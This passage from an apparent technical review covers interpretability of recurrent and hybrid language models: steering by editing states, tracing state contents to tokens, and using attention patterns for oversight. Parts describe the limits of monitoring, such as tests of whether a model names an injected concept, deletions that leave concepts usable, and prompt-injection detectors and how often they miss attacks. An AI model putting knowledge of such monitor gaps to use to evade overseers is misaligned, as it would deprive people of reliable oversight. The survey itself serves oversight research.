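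Paulo and colleagues compared recurrent models with transformers by editing the residual stream. Mamba 2.8B and the transformer BTLM-3B are a good pair to compare because they are similar in size and were trained on the same dataset. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and by at most 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. These are best cases, because they come from the layer with the largest effect at each steering strength. Mamba responded somewhat less than BTLM on many of the behaviours, and sycophancy barely changed in either model. Among the larger models, the recurrent RWKV-v5 responded less but more predictably than Llama 2, whose response did not always grow with the strength of the edit.

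Editing the state also changed behaviour in both recurrent models. Combining it with a residual edit usually helped slightly, but the combined effect was always smaller than the sum of the separate effects. For survival instinct in Mamba, adding the state edit slightly reduced the response. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the residual edit already changes the state, since each layer uses the residual stream to compute what it writes there. Editing the state directly would then partly repeat that change.

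Recurrent models were slightly harder to steer than transformers with the same kind of edit. The state edits show only that recurrent models offer an additional place to intervene, and the experiment did not test a comparable edit to a transformer's cache. None of these results supports the hypothesis that recurrent models are easier to steer.

Paulo and colleagues also changed what RWKV-v5 wrote by editing its state, this time only once, at the last token before the response. When they asked for a story about dogs, a vector made from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English" produced a story in French about a dog called Harry. Another vector, made from instructions to write about hate and about love, produced a story about sullen dogs with charred fur.

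These stories are selected examples, reported without a success rate. They also don't show that the edit itself lasted. Once a model has written a few words of French, those words become part of its input and would tend to keep it writing in French, even if the gates had removed the edit by then.

### Scaling a layer's activations

Mohan and colleagues report much larger effects, but they aimed to improve a model's performance rather than to control a particular behaviour. They worked mainly on a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, 24 layers and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. To choose a layer, they broke each layer's parameters into components and measured how evenly the components shared that layer's influence. This measure peaked at layer 20, which they interpret as a bottleneck that forces varied information through a few parameters.

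To choose what to edit within the layer, they first unrolled its updates into a table of token-to-token weights. They used these weights to average the layer's vectors over a text into one summary vector of 768 numbers, whose individual channels they call "subspaces". They kept the 668 channels that varied most across texts, set each to zero in turn, and measured the change in next-token accuracy. They then applied a multiplier of five to 435 channels whose removal lowered accuracy by more than 2 per cent, and a multiplier of two to another 155 whose removal made little difference.

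This raised performance by an average of 8.27 per cent over five models and six benchmarks, without tuning for each task, according to the conference abstract by Mohan and colleagues. Their full paper gives the same average for seven models. The benchmarks cover question answering, reasoning, following instructions and long texts.

Mohan and colleagues call the numbers they edit hidden states, but these are very probably not the recurrent state. Their procedure edits one vector of 768 numbers at each token, while the state of one layer in this model has 768 × 2 × 16 = 24,576 numbers by the usual formula. The edit's shape matches the layer's output, which goes into the residual stream. However, one of their diagrams places the edit at the step that computes how strongly each token updates the state. An edit there would change what is later written to the state and how its contents fade, but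 would not directly edit those contents.

The edit also scales 590 of the 768 channels, far more than the word "bottleneck" suggests. The results are hard to reconcile. On the text used for tuning, multiplying by five raised next-token accuracy only from 47.0 to 48.5 per cent. In another test, deleting the whole group of 668 channels raised accuracy from 63.5 to 78 per cent, although deleting many of them individually had lowered it. Mohan and colleagues argue that the layer concentrates information too much, so both amplifying and removing these channels can help. If so, an operator can't tell from a channel's importance whether to amplify or remove it.

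Their results on the instruction-following benchmark also conflict. They report their largest gain there, 17.5 per cent, but in a separate comparison of layers, accuracy is 72.5 per cent both with and without steering at layer 20.

The tests of long-context performance used short texts. The long-context benchmark among the six used 1,000 tokens, and two further tests used 256 and 100. On the 1,000-token test, the small model's success rate at finding a hidden item rose from 84 to 92 per cent with the edit. None of these tests measured whether the edit helps a model use something it read many thousands of tokens earlier.

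### Replacing one concept with another

Wang and Reid edited the recurrent state itself. Their Jacobian lens gives each vocabulary word a direction in the state, and they used these directions to replace one concept (the source) with another (the target). They compared three kinds of edit. In the formulas below, $x$ is the state laid out as a vector, and $a$ and $b$ are the source and target directions, each of length one.

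**Coordinate exchange** comes from Gurnee and colleagues' work on transformers. It swaps the amounts of the two directions in $x$. With $d = b - a$, the result is

$$x - 2d\,\frac{d \cdot x}{d \cdot d}$$

**Signed transfer** measures how much of the source is present, removes that amount, and adds the same amount of the target:

$$x + (x \cdot a)(b - a)$$

**Sign-guarded steering**, which Wang and Reid introduced, uses the size of the source's reading but ignores its sign:

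$$x + |x \cdot a|\,(b - a)$$

The sign matters because a reading can be negative. Suppose the source and target directions don't overlap, and write their readings as a pair, source first:

| Edit | Starting from (0.8, 0.1) | Starting from (−0.5, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate exchange | (0.1, 0.8) | (0.2, −0.5) |
| Signed transfer | (0, 0.9) | (0, −0.3) |
| Sign-guarded steering | (0, 0.9) | (−1, 0.7) |

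All three edits strengthen the target when the source starts out strong. When the source reading is negative, only the guarded edit strengthens the target, while exchange and signed transfer weaken it.

Wang and Reid applied the edits at every token of the prompt, across the middle half of the layers. The layers also carried the state edits forward. In the simplest test, the prompt asked for a member of a category, such as a country, and Wang and Reid might try to change the model's answer from "Canada" to "Brazil". The target word had to start outside the model's top ten predictions, and a trial counted as a success if the word entered the top five.

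| Model | Trials | Exchange, state and residual | Guarded, state and residual | Exchange, state only | Guarded, state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 446 | 85 | 426 | 31 | 290 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 335 | 114 | 333 | 1 | 258 |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | 728 | 207 | 677 | 7 | 662 |
| Nemotron 3.5 (hybrid) | 621 | 130 | 621 | 0 | 489 |

Guarded edits to the state alone worked in 65 to 91 per cent of trials. Edits of the same size in random directions never worked in Mamba-1 or Mamba-2, and worked at most 10 times in Mamba-3 and 17 times in Nemotron. This is strong evidence that the directions found for reading the state can also be used to steer a model's next output.

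On Mamba-2, signed transfer in the state alone never succeeded, while the guarded version, which ignores the sign, succeeded 258 times. One plausible reason is that the source's reading changes sign from token to token. Signed edits would then partly cancel as they accumulate in the state, while guarded edits would all add up in the same direction.

That build-up also makes the guarded edits larger, and Wang and Reid did not match the sizes of the different edits. When they held guarded edits on Mamba-2's state to a small fixed size, the target reached the top five in 49 of 335 trials, but its rank improved in 332. When they reversed the full-sized edit, the target's rank fell in every trial. So the edit's direction was almost always right, but moving the target into the top five usually took a larger edit.

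Guarded edits to the residual stream alone still succeeded more often than guarded edits to the state alone in all four models, with 291 successes against 258 on Mamba-2 and 605 against 489 on Nemotron. The recurrent models were also no easier to steer than the transformer Pythia, where signed transfer in the residual stream succeeded in all 399 trials.

### Naming an injected concept

Wang and Reid also inserted a concept without replacing another, to see whether the model could name it. They told the model that a researcher might inject a concept into its activations and asked whether it detected one. They then supplied the beginning of the answer, which already stated that the model detected an injected thought, and stopped just before the word for the concept. To pass, the model had to rank the injected word first.

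| Model | Injected into the state | Injected into the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 0 of 99 | 0 of 99 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 4 of 99 | 0 of 99 |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | 49 of 101 | 6 of 101 |
| Nemotron 3.5 (hybrid) | 93 of 99 | 0 of 99 |
| Pythia 2.8B (transformer) | no recurrent state | 2 of 99 |

In one Nemotron trial, the word "lightning" rose from 25,338th place to first. The injections were eight times the average size of the numbers they were added to. Sizes in the state and the residual stream aren't directly comparable, and the state injection may have had an advantage because it persists after the question ends, when the model is about to name the word.

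The supplied opening makes this a weak test of whether a model can notice tampering. The model never has to decide whether anything happened, and an edit that only makes "lightning" a likely next word would count as a success. An overseer couldn't conclude from Nemotron's 93 successes that it would report an unexpected change to its state, or correctly say "no" when nobody had changed it.

### Answers that depend on the new concept

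In a harder test, the correct answer is something the edited concept implies. In one question, the model has to identify Einstein and give his first name. After an edit replaces Einstein with Newton, the correct answer is "Isaac", and "Newton" counts as a failure. Wang and Reid ran 90 such edits on each model.

Exchange, applied to the state and residual stream together, gave the requested answer in 6 trials on Mamba-1, 7 on Mamba-2, 6 on Mamba-3 and 15 on Nemotron. It succeeded in 5 trials on Pythia, which has only a residual stream to edit. Most failures left the model's first output token unchanged.

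Guarded edits failed differently, often making the model output the new concept itself (37 trials on Mamba-2, 74 on Mamba-3 and 73 on Nemotron). In the Einstein example, all four recurrent models answered "Newton". An operator who checked only whether the model named Newton would wrongly conclude that the edit had worked. Pythia also output the new concept in 72 trials, so this failure isn't unique to recurrent models.

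The place of the edit mattered as much as the method. The table gives the number of requested answers out of 90, along with how many of the original questions each model answered correctly before any edit:

| Model | Correct before editing | Residual, signed | Residual, guarded | State, signed | State, guarded | Both, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 20 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
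| Mamba-2 2.7B | 25 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | 27 | 3 | 0 | 12 | 16 | 0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 49 | 31 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 19 | 9 | 2 | – | – | – |

Unedited models already gave the requested answer in up to two trials, so a count of 1 or 2 is not evidence that an edit worked. The state was the best place to edit only in Mamba-3. For Mamba-1 and Nemotron, the comparison somewhat favours the residual stream, because Wang and Reid edited 12 state layers in each model but 33 residual layers in Mamba-1 and 27 in Nemotron. Using a different version of the state lens on all 33 state layers in Mamba-1's middle half raised the signed result from 1 to 7.

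On Mamba-3, guarded edits to the state alone produced the requested answer 16 times, but adding the residual edit reduced this to zero. One question was about an animal's nose, and the edit replaced an elephant with a snake. The model correctly answered "tongue" with the state edit alone, but "snake" with both edits. In 11 of the 16 successful trials, adding the residual edit made the model name the replacement instead of answering the question. Perhaps the two edits together made the word "snake" so likely that it displaced the answer, or perhaps the residual edit disrupted the model's processing of the question. Wang and Reid did not save the data needed to distinguish these explanations.

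The low counts partly reflect weak models. Most of the Mamba models answered fewer than a third of the original questions correctly, so they could hardly use a new concept reliably either. Nemotron, the most capable model in the group, answered 49 correctly, and signed transfer in both the state and the residual stream redirected 29 of those, a much more useful rate. But this did no better overall than signed transfer in the residual stream alone, so there was no benefit from also editing the state.

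How well a lens could read a model poorly predicted whether edits would redirect it. Nemotron's residual lens beat the simple logit lens on only one of six reading tasks, yet edits worked best in the residual stream. Although Mamba-2's state was readable on most of the same tasks, guarded edits to it produced only 2 of 90 requested answers.

Wang and Reid also tried removing concepts from Mamba-2's state instead of replacing them. At each token, in every layer in the middle half of the model, they deleted up to ten of the word directions that best described the state. All 37 answers that were correct before the deletion stayed correct. The model may have kept other copies of the necessary information in the residual stream or in parts of the state that the lens did not detect. An overseer who deletes an unwanted concept everywhere the lens detects it therefore can't assume that the model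 has stopped using it.

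## Tracing state contents back to particular tokens

An auditor who finds a bank account number in a model's state will usually want to know where it came from, because a number the user typed is harmless, but the same number from a web page with hidden instructions may be part of an attack. In a transformer, each cache entry has a position, which at least gives the auditor a place to start looking. A recurrent state has no positions, so the auditor generally can't identify the source from a snapshot alone. If the text was recorded, the auditor can rerun the model on it and compute each token's share of the state, exactly within one layer and approximately across the whole model.

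### What a snapshot leaves undetermined

Suppose a layer's state is a single number that starts at 0, and the gate is 0.5 at every step. Two different texts each make three writes:

| Writes | State after each token | What is left of each write at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 4, 4, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 3 |

Both texts leave a state of 3, but the three tokens contributed equally in the first text, while the last token contributed everything in the second. Knowing the gates doesn't help, because they are the same in both. A snapshot of the state can therefore contain everything needed to predict the model's behavior without showing which tokens the state's contents came from.

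Real states have many more numbers, but each token also adds many more unknowns. A Qwen3.5 head's state has 16,384 numbers, and each token's write combines a key and a value of 128 numbers each, which adds 256 unknowns. After about 64 tokens, there are as many unknowns as numbers in the state, and most texts are much longer than that.

A model computes its writes to the state from text, so only some writes are possible. An auditor with the model's weights could in principle guess texts and run the model on each until one reproduced the snapshot. But even with only 20 tokens from a 50,000-token vocabulary, there are about $10^{94}$ possible texts, which is too many to try.

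### Splitting the state with a replay

A replay recovers the gate, key, value and write at every token. For a layer whose state only fades, the auditor can then substitute each update into the next. With $W_j$ for the write at token $j$:

$$S_1 = W_1, \qquad S_2 = a_2 W_1 + W_2, \qquad S_3 = a_3 a_2 W_1 + a_3 W_2 + W_3$$

and in general

$$S_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \left(a_t a_{t-1} \cdots a_{j+1}\right) W_j$$

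The state is a sum with one term per token, and each term is that token's write multiplied by all the later gates. For the writes 4, 2 and 1, the terms are 0.5 × 0.5 × 4, 0.5 × 2 and 1, which gives the equal shares in the table. *LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) derives this for Mamba-2 and for Mamba-1, where every number in the state has its own gates. Multiplying each term by $C_t$ splits the layer's output by token, and researchers can plot the resulting weights like an attention pattern.

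In a delta-rule layer, a matrix takes the place of the gate:

$$S_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} M_t M_{t-1} \cdots M_{j+1}\, \beta_j k_j v_j^{\top}, \qquad M_i = \alpha_i (I - \beta_i k_i k_i^{\top})$$

The order of the matrices now matters, but there is still one term per token and the terms still add up exactly.

Take the meeting that moves from Monday to Friday, with no fading and a write strength of 1. When both writes use the key $(1, 0)$, the second token's matrix turns the Monday write into zeros:

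$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Friday's token gets credit for the whole state, which is right, because nothing of Monday is left in it. When Friday arrives under the overlapping key $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead, the state splits into

$$S_2 = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & 0 \\ -0.48 & 0 \end{pmatrix}}_{\text{Monday's token}} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}}_{\text{Friday's token}}$$

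So a mixture that nobody could separate by looking at the matrix comes apart cleanly once the keys are known.

An auditor could also split the state exactly by crediting each token with the change it made on arrival. With identical keys, Monday's token changes the top row of the state by $(1, 0)$, and Friday's changes it by $(-1, 1)$, removing Monday and adding Friday. These changes also add up to $(0, 1)$. The unrolled sum is better for finding what remains of each write, while the record of changes also shows which token did the erasing.

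### What the exact split leaves out

The unrolled sum treats the gates and keys as fixed, although the model computes them from the text. In the example with writes of 4, 2 and 1, the third token gets a share of +1, but the state fell from 4 to 3 when it arrived. If a different third token had written nothing and left the gate fully open, the state would have stayed at 4, so the real token lowered the state by 1 despite its positive share. An auditor therefore can't use a token's share to determine what would have happened without it.

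The split also applies to positions in one layer, and in an upper layer a position's write can contain information about more than its own word. If a write near the end of a paragraph summarises the whole paragraph, the split will attribute the summary to the position where it was written. To find the original words, the auditor has to continue the trace through every layer below.

The state of an older recurrent network can't be traced even this far, because the network applies a nonlinear function at every token. With tanh, a common choice, one contribution of 1 gives 0.76, and two added together give 0.96. Whichever contribution is counted first appears to add 0.76, and the other appears to add 0.20. Researchers can choose a rule for dividing the total, but no such rule follows from the network's arithmetic.

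### A delay of one position

Mamba's short convolution, which comes just before the write to the state, also makes it harder to trace state contents to particular tokens. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Universality* that a small Mamba model often uses this convolution to store a token's information one position late.

Wang and colleagues gave the 130-million-parameter model random sequences in which token B follows token A, and A appears again later. Language models tend to predict B after the second A. To find out how the information travels, they also ran the model with a different token in place of B, inserted internal values from that run into the normal run at one place at a time, and measured how far B's score fell.

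The state of layer 17, just before the second A, mattered most. Replacing it lowered the score by 8 to 10 points, depending on the distance between the two As, while no other layer's state lowered it by much more than 2. Wang and colleagues then replaced the input to layer 17's recurrence at single positions:

| Position replaced | Change in B's score |
|---|---|
| B itself | −0.01 to 0 |
| The token after B | −16.8 to −9.1 |
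| Two tokens after B | −0.3 to +0.5 |

Before the convolution, replacing the input at B's own position did lower the score, by 9 to 15 points, and replacing A with another token lowered it by 8 to 11. The convolution had therefore carried both A and B forward to the next position, and the layer wrote them into its state from there.

An unrolled sum for this layer would credit whichever token followed B. If a password ended a sentence, for instance, the trace might point to the full stop. A tool can correct for this by including the convolution. Wang and colleagues saw the same delay when the model had to identify which of two people in a sentence receives an object, but they don't know why it develops. They also didn't test for it in larger models or in delta-rule layers, which have the same kind of convolution.

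### Extending the split to a full layer

Pitorro and Treviso's LaTIM method extends the unrolled sum to an entire Mamba layer, including the convolution and output gate. For each pair of positions, it computes the vector that the earlier position contributes to the later one's output, then reduces that vector to a score, such as its length.

Mamba applies a nonlinear function, SiLU, between the convolution and the recurrence, which makes it difficult to separate the contributions of individual tokens. SiLU of 2 is 1.76, but splitting the 2 into two 1s, applying SiLU to each, and adding the results gives only 1.46. Pitorro and Treviso still apply SiLU to each token's contribution separately, because the other approximations they tried had larger errors. In a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2, the average error was 0.21 in the first third of the layers and 0.57 in the last third.

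They also removed SiLU from the model and trained it on roughly a billion more tokens. The error fell to zero, and the model scored 83.3 on a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 83.6 for a model that had the same extra training but kept SiLU. Developers could apparently make these layers easier to trace with little loss of quality, at least for a small model on one task, although the tracing would still treat the gates as given.

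To test LaTIM, Pitorro and Treviso trained small models to repeat a string of 50 tokens. A good method should link each copied token to its source or to a neighbour of the source. LaTIM scored an AUROC of 0.98 on Mamba-2, against 0.79 for the plain unrolled weights, and 0.88 against 0.84 on Mamba-1. The test assumes that the model draws each copied token from its source, and Pitorro and Treviso didn't check this by changing the source tokens.

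They also compared the scores with human judgements of which German word corresponds to which English word in a translation. In the best layer of two Mamba-1 models, LaTIM's error rates were 0.46 and 0.44, compared with 0.84 and 0.85 for the plain weights. But finding the best layer required the human judgements, which an auditor wouldn't have. A version of LaTIM that combines all layers had error rates of 0.68 and 0.69 on the same models.

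LaTIM also needs far more computing resources for long texts, because it works on pairs of positions. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs, and in the 370-million-parameter model each pair has a vector of 1,024 numbers. That makes about half a billion numbers per layer before the method reduces them to scores.

### Passing credit back through every layer

MambaLRP, an earlier method, did better on the translation test when both methods had to cover the whole model, with error rates of 0.50 and 0.47. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) adapted a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. The technique starts from the model's score for an answer and passes it back through the layers, dividing it among the inputs at each step. The total should stay the same throughout.

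The simplest version multiplies each input by the gradient, the rate at which the answer's score changes with that input. In Mamba this breaks the rule in three places: the output gate, the SiLU function and the recurrence. The output gate multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If each grows by 1 per cent, their product grows by about 2 per cent, so this method doubles the credit. MambaLRP corrects this by halving it. In SiLU, MambaLRP treats part of the function as a constant. In the recurrence, it treats $A_t$, $C_t$ and the factors that scale the write as constants. This change to the recurrence amounts to applying the unrolled sum in every layer, so MambaLRP also gives a token no credit for closing a gate.

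Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested MambaLRP by deleting words in order of the credit it assigned them. If the credit is right, deleting the most important words first should quickly lower the answer's score, and deleting the least important first should barely change it. The measure is the difference between the two curves, so higher is better. On film reviews with Mamba 2.8B, MambaLRP scored 1.157, a method based on the unrolled weights scored 0.341, and the simple gradient method scored −0.043, about the same as a random order. In a smaller Mamba, dropping the rule for the recurrence cut MambaLRP's score from 1.978 to 0.577. Dropping either of the other two rules lowered it much less.

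The method needs one forward and one backward pass, and its memory use grows with the length of the text because it stores the activations and gradients. On short biographies and a 130-million-parameter model, it took 0.03 seconds, while integrated gradients, a standard method that repeats the calculation many times, took 0.97 seconds.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hid the passkey 6300 in a long text that also contained the phrase "Pass the key to room 6300". The model gave the correct passkey, but MambaLRP traced the digits to the room number. An overseer who checked only the answer would have counted this as a successful retrieval.

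### Giving credit to the gates

A method can credit the gates if it compares two runs of the model instead of analysing one. For example, a state of 2 is multiplied by a gate of 1 in the first run, and a state of 4 is multiplied by a gate of 0.5 in the second. Both runs leave 2 because two changes cancel out. The state rises by 2 while the gate averages 0.75, which contributes +1.5. The gate falls by 0.5 while the state averages 3, which contributes −1.5. The tokens that raised the state get positive credit, and the token that lowered the gate gets negative credit. A method that treated the gate as a constant would miss the negative credit.

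*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) applies this approach to image classifiers built from Mamba layers. The method beat MambaLRP when the deletion test replaced parts of the image with its average colour, but only matched it when the test blurred those parts. Kakati and Puhan also warn that credits can add up exactly and still fail to predict the effect of changing part of the model's computation.

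Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, apply the same idea to language models with attention and Gated DeltaNet layers. They run the model on the original prompt and on a copy in which an end-of-text marker replaces every token under study. They keep the response fixed and try to explain the change in its log-probability.

DeltaTrace then works backwards through the model. Ordinary gradients describe the effect of a tiny change, but replacing words is a large change. So at each operation, DeltaTrace divides the actual change in the output by the change in the input. When several inputs change together, it divides their joint effect among them. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, it passes credit from each reading of the state back through all the earlier updates, and at each update it assigns some to the value, the key, the gate and the write strength. Liang and colleagues do this calculation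 twice, swapping the roles of the two runs the second time, and average the results. The tokens' credits can be positive or negative, and in principle they add up to the measured change.

DeltaTrace was tested on 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. On Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid model, it was compared with FlashTrace, an earlier method for long responses. When the task was to find the numbers stored under two keys in a long text, the 10 per cent of tokens that DeltaTrace credited most included 71.9 per cent of the relevant evidence, against 52.9 per cent for FlashTrace. With eight keys, the figures fell to 14.6 per cent for DeltaTrace and 10.7 per cent for FlashTrace. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, DeltaTrace found every supporting fact in 95.8 per cent of 48 examples, and FlashTrace did so in 58.3 per cent.

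DeltaTrace also did better on 9 of the 13 tasks in a deletion test. This test somewhat favours it, since the test deletes tokens by inserting the same end-of-text marker that DeltaTrace uses for its comparison run.

DeltaTrace needs two forward passes and one backward pass, and its extra memory grows in proportion to the length of the text. On 16 examples with Qwen3-8B, a transformer, DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds in total and FlashTrace took 12.2. Liang and colleagues don't report times for the hybrid.

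A more direct method is to mask one part of the prompt at a time and rerun the model. On the two-key task with Qwen3-8B, this found 39.1 per cent of the evidence, compared with 67.2 per cent for DeltaTrace. One likely weakness is that when two passages contain the same fact, masking only one of them may not change the output.

All these tests trace a model's answer, but the auditor with the bank account number wants to trace something in the state. DeltaTrace can start from any single number that the model's computation produces, so an auditor could start from a probe's reading of the state. Liang and colleagues did not test this.

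### Recurrent layers compared with attention layers

Liang and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between a transformer and a hybrid in which three quarters of the sequence-processing layers are recurrent. These are DeltaTrace's scores on four of the tasks. Lower scores are better on the deletion test.

| Task | Evidence found, Qwen3-8B (transformer) | Evidence found, Qwen3.5-9B (hybrid) | Deletion score, Qwen3-8B | Deletion score, Qwen3.5-9B |
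|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 67.2% | 71.9% | 0.072 | 0.100 |
| Eight values under one key | 25.2% | 26.4% | 0.116 | 0.221 |
| Following a variable through six steps | 95.4% | 97.4% | 0.111 | 0.115 |
| HotpotQA | 85.4% | 95.8% | 0.028 | 0.147 |

On all 11 tasks with marked evidence, DeltaTrace found more of that evidence when applied to the hybrid, but its deletion scores were worse on the hybrid for 11 of the 13 tasks. FlashTrace's deletion scores were worse on the hybrid for all 13, so the cause may be the model rather than either method. If the hybrid draws on more of the prompt, its score will fall slowly as tokens are deleted, even when the ranking is perfect. The models also differ in size and training, so none of these gaps can be attributed to recurrence alone.

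A comparison within one model avoids that problem. In *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs*, Jiang, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) tried to speed up a 12-billion-parameter NVIDIA hybrid that answers questions about videos. They kept only about a quarter of the video tokens, choosing those that one layer's weights suggested were most relevant to the question. Choosing by the first attention layer lowered average accuracy by 1.23 points, from 61.97, and choosing by the first Mamba layer lowered it by 2.27. Depth may explain some of the difference, because choosing by the second Mamba layer lowered accuracy by only 1.60 points.

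Those Mamba scores leave out the gates and use only the match between what a token wrote to the state and what the question reads from it. When Jiang and colleagues used the exact unrolled weight instead, accuracy fell by up to 8.1 points. In some layers, the later gates had shrunk the weights of early video tokens to almost nothing, however relevant the tokens were. An early token may still affect the answer through other layers, so weights that correctly describe one layer's output can be a poor guide to which tokens the model's answer depends on.

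Recurrent layers also spread importance across more tokens. Jiang and colleagues measured the share of tokens that makes up 80 per cent of a layer's total importance. The average was 10.9 per cent in a comparable transformer and 30.6 per cent in the hybrid, where the Mamba layers were less concentrated than the attention layers. An investigator would therefore have about three times as many candidate tokens to check in the hybrid.

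Tracing a hybrid through its attention layers alone would miss part of the path, even though those layers do most of the exact retrieval. In the hybrids studied in *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), linear-attention layers build the query that an attention layer then uses to look something up. Removing the earliest linear-attention layer cut retrieval accuracy to 0.05 or less, even with every attention layer intact, and transplanting a recurrent state from one run to another changed what the model retrieved. The attention pattern would show which entry the model looked up, but the reason it chose that entry could lie in the recurrent state.

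## Attention patterns as evidence and what can replace them

An investigator can print a transformer's attention patterns, one row of weights per head and token, without training a probe or making an approximation. A purely recurrent model doesn't have these rows, but unrolling a recurrent layer produces a table of weights called implicit attention. How much an overseer loses depends on how good attention patterns are as evidence and how well implicit attention can replace them.

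### Reading one row

The best-known example of a readable pattern is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what followed it. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) traces its discovery to Elhage and colleagues (2021).

Suppose a text reads "Dr Ruiz called and Dr", with one token per word. In an earlier layer, another head has added information about the previous word to each position, so the position of "Ruiz" now also holds "preceded by Dr". At the second "Dr", the induction head's query matches positions preceded by "Dr". Say the match with "Ruiz" scores 5 and every other position scores 1. Attention exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, so the weight on "Ruiz" is

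$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5} + 4e^{1}} \approx 0.93$$

| Position | Dr | Ruiz | called | and | Dr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.017 | 0.932 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

The head copies the value stored at "Ruiz", which makes "Ruiz" the likely next word. This row shows which earlier position the head drew on, but not why. To explain why, an investigator also needs the pattern of the earlier head that linked "Ruiz" to the word before it.

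### Three uses in oversight

Attention patterns can help catch claims that a model's source document doesn't support. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on the attention patterns of five transformers and tested it on a sixth, rotating through all six. Averaged over three tasks, the detector's AUROC for spotting unsupported tokens was 0.69, compared with 0.60 for the best alternative, the model's own token probabilities. The detector also uses those probabilities, but it scored 0.66 without them.

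Probes on hidden activations scored 0.51 in the same test, barely better than guessing. The test measured how well probes transfer between models, so it is weak evidence about probes trained and used on one model. Attention patterns don't transfer automatically either. Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared the 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7B with the heads in the same places in Mistral-7B, on one unsupported token, and found a correlation of only 0.04. They had to design LEMON to ignore the numbering of heads.

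An AUROC of 0.69 is modest. Detectors trained on labelled answers can score higher on other tasks. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) cites an AUROC of 0.889 on a set of trivia questions for the method in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025).

What these detectors pick up is less clear. LEMON also scored 0.68, against 0.54 for token probabilities, on ten models that answered from memory without a document, so it may not simply be detecting when a model stops attending to its source. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that several such detectors in effect track attention sinks, which are tokens that draw large weights whatever they contain. A detector can be useful even if no one knows why it works, but its score is then poor evidence of what caused an error.

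The second use is detecting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input. The basic signal, as *Heads of Security* (2026) describes it, is that certain heads shift their attention from the genuine instruction to the malicious one. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on the attention weights from each input token to each token of the genuine instruction, across all heads. The classifier distinguishes inputs whose instructions conflict with the task, inputs whose instructions support it, and inputs with no instructions.

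They compared it with other detectors on Qwen3-8B, in eight fields such as coding and shopping. A direct injection comes from the user, and an indirect one arrives in a tool's output. These are the ranges across the eight fields, with AlignSentinel's better version in the first row:

| What the detector reads | Direct: missed | Direct: false alarms | Indirect: missed | Indirect: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
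| Attention weights of all heads (AlignSentinel) | 0% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Attention weights of a few chosen heads (Attention Tracker) | 49–95% | 0–2% | 1–49% | 1–15% |
| Residual-stream activations | 9–40% | 4–33% | 10–39% | 1–37% |
| The text alone | 0–72% | 0–25% | 0–17% | 0–3% |

The first row probably overstates how well the method works, because GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test examples. On rule-following examples from an outside benchmark, the same version missed 4 to 10 per cent of conflicting instructions, depending on the model. The last two rows matter most for recurrent models, since neither method needs attention patterns. A classifier that uses only the text catches most indirect injections. Attention weights helped most with direct injections, where the wording of a legitimate request and an attack can be very similar.

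The third use is tracing an answer to its source passages. *OmniTrace* (2026) averages the attention weights over all heads in the last third of the layers and adds up the share that falls on each source. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) relies on a single head that attends to the answer's location in the text.

How well attention weights show what a model used depends heavily on the head. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads a report and answers a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head attends to the three distances mentioned in the answer, while two others attend to seemingly unrelated parts of the report. The paper's method, AT2, deletes random passages from training examples, measures how the answer's probability changes, and learns from this how much to count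 each head's attention. It can then identify the sources of a new answer from the attention weights alone, about as well as methods that need many deletions per answer.

Even an accurate attribution score can mislead a reader who treats it as a citation. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) found that a passage supporting the answer may score low because the model also learned the fact in training.

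### Whether the weights explain anything

Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) challenged the practice of treating attention weights as the reasons for a model's prediction. They studied small classifiers in which a recurrent network read the text and a single attention layer averaged its outputs. The weights agreed only weakly with gradient-based measures of each word's importance. For many inputs, Jain and Wallace could also find a very different set of weights that barely changed the prediction. They argued that if two conflicting sets of weights lead to the same answer, an investigator can't present either as the reason for it.

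This is possible for two reasons. If two positions hold the same value, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same result as 0.1 and 0.9. A large weight on a small value can also contribute less than a small weight on a large value. For example, 0.9 times 0.1 is 0.09, while 0.1 times 5 is 0.5.

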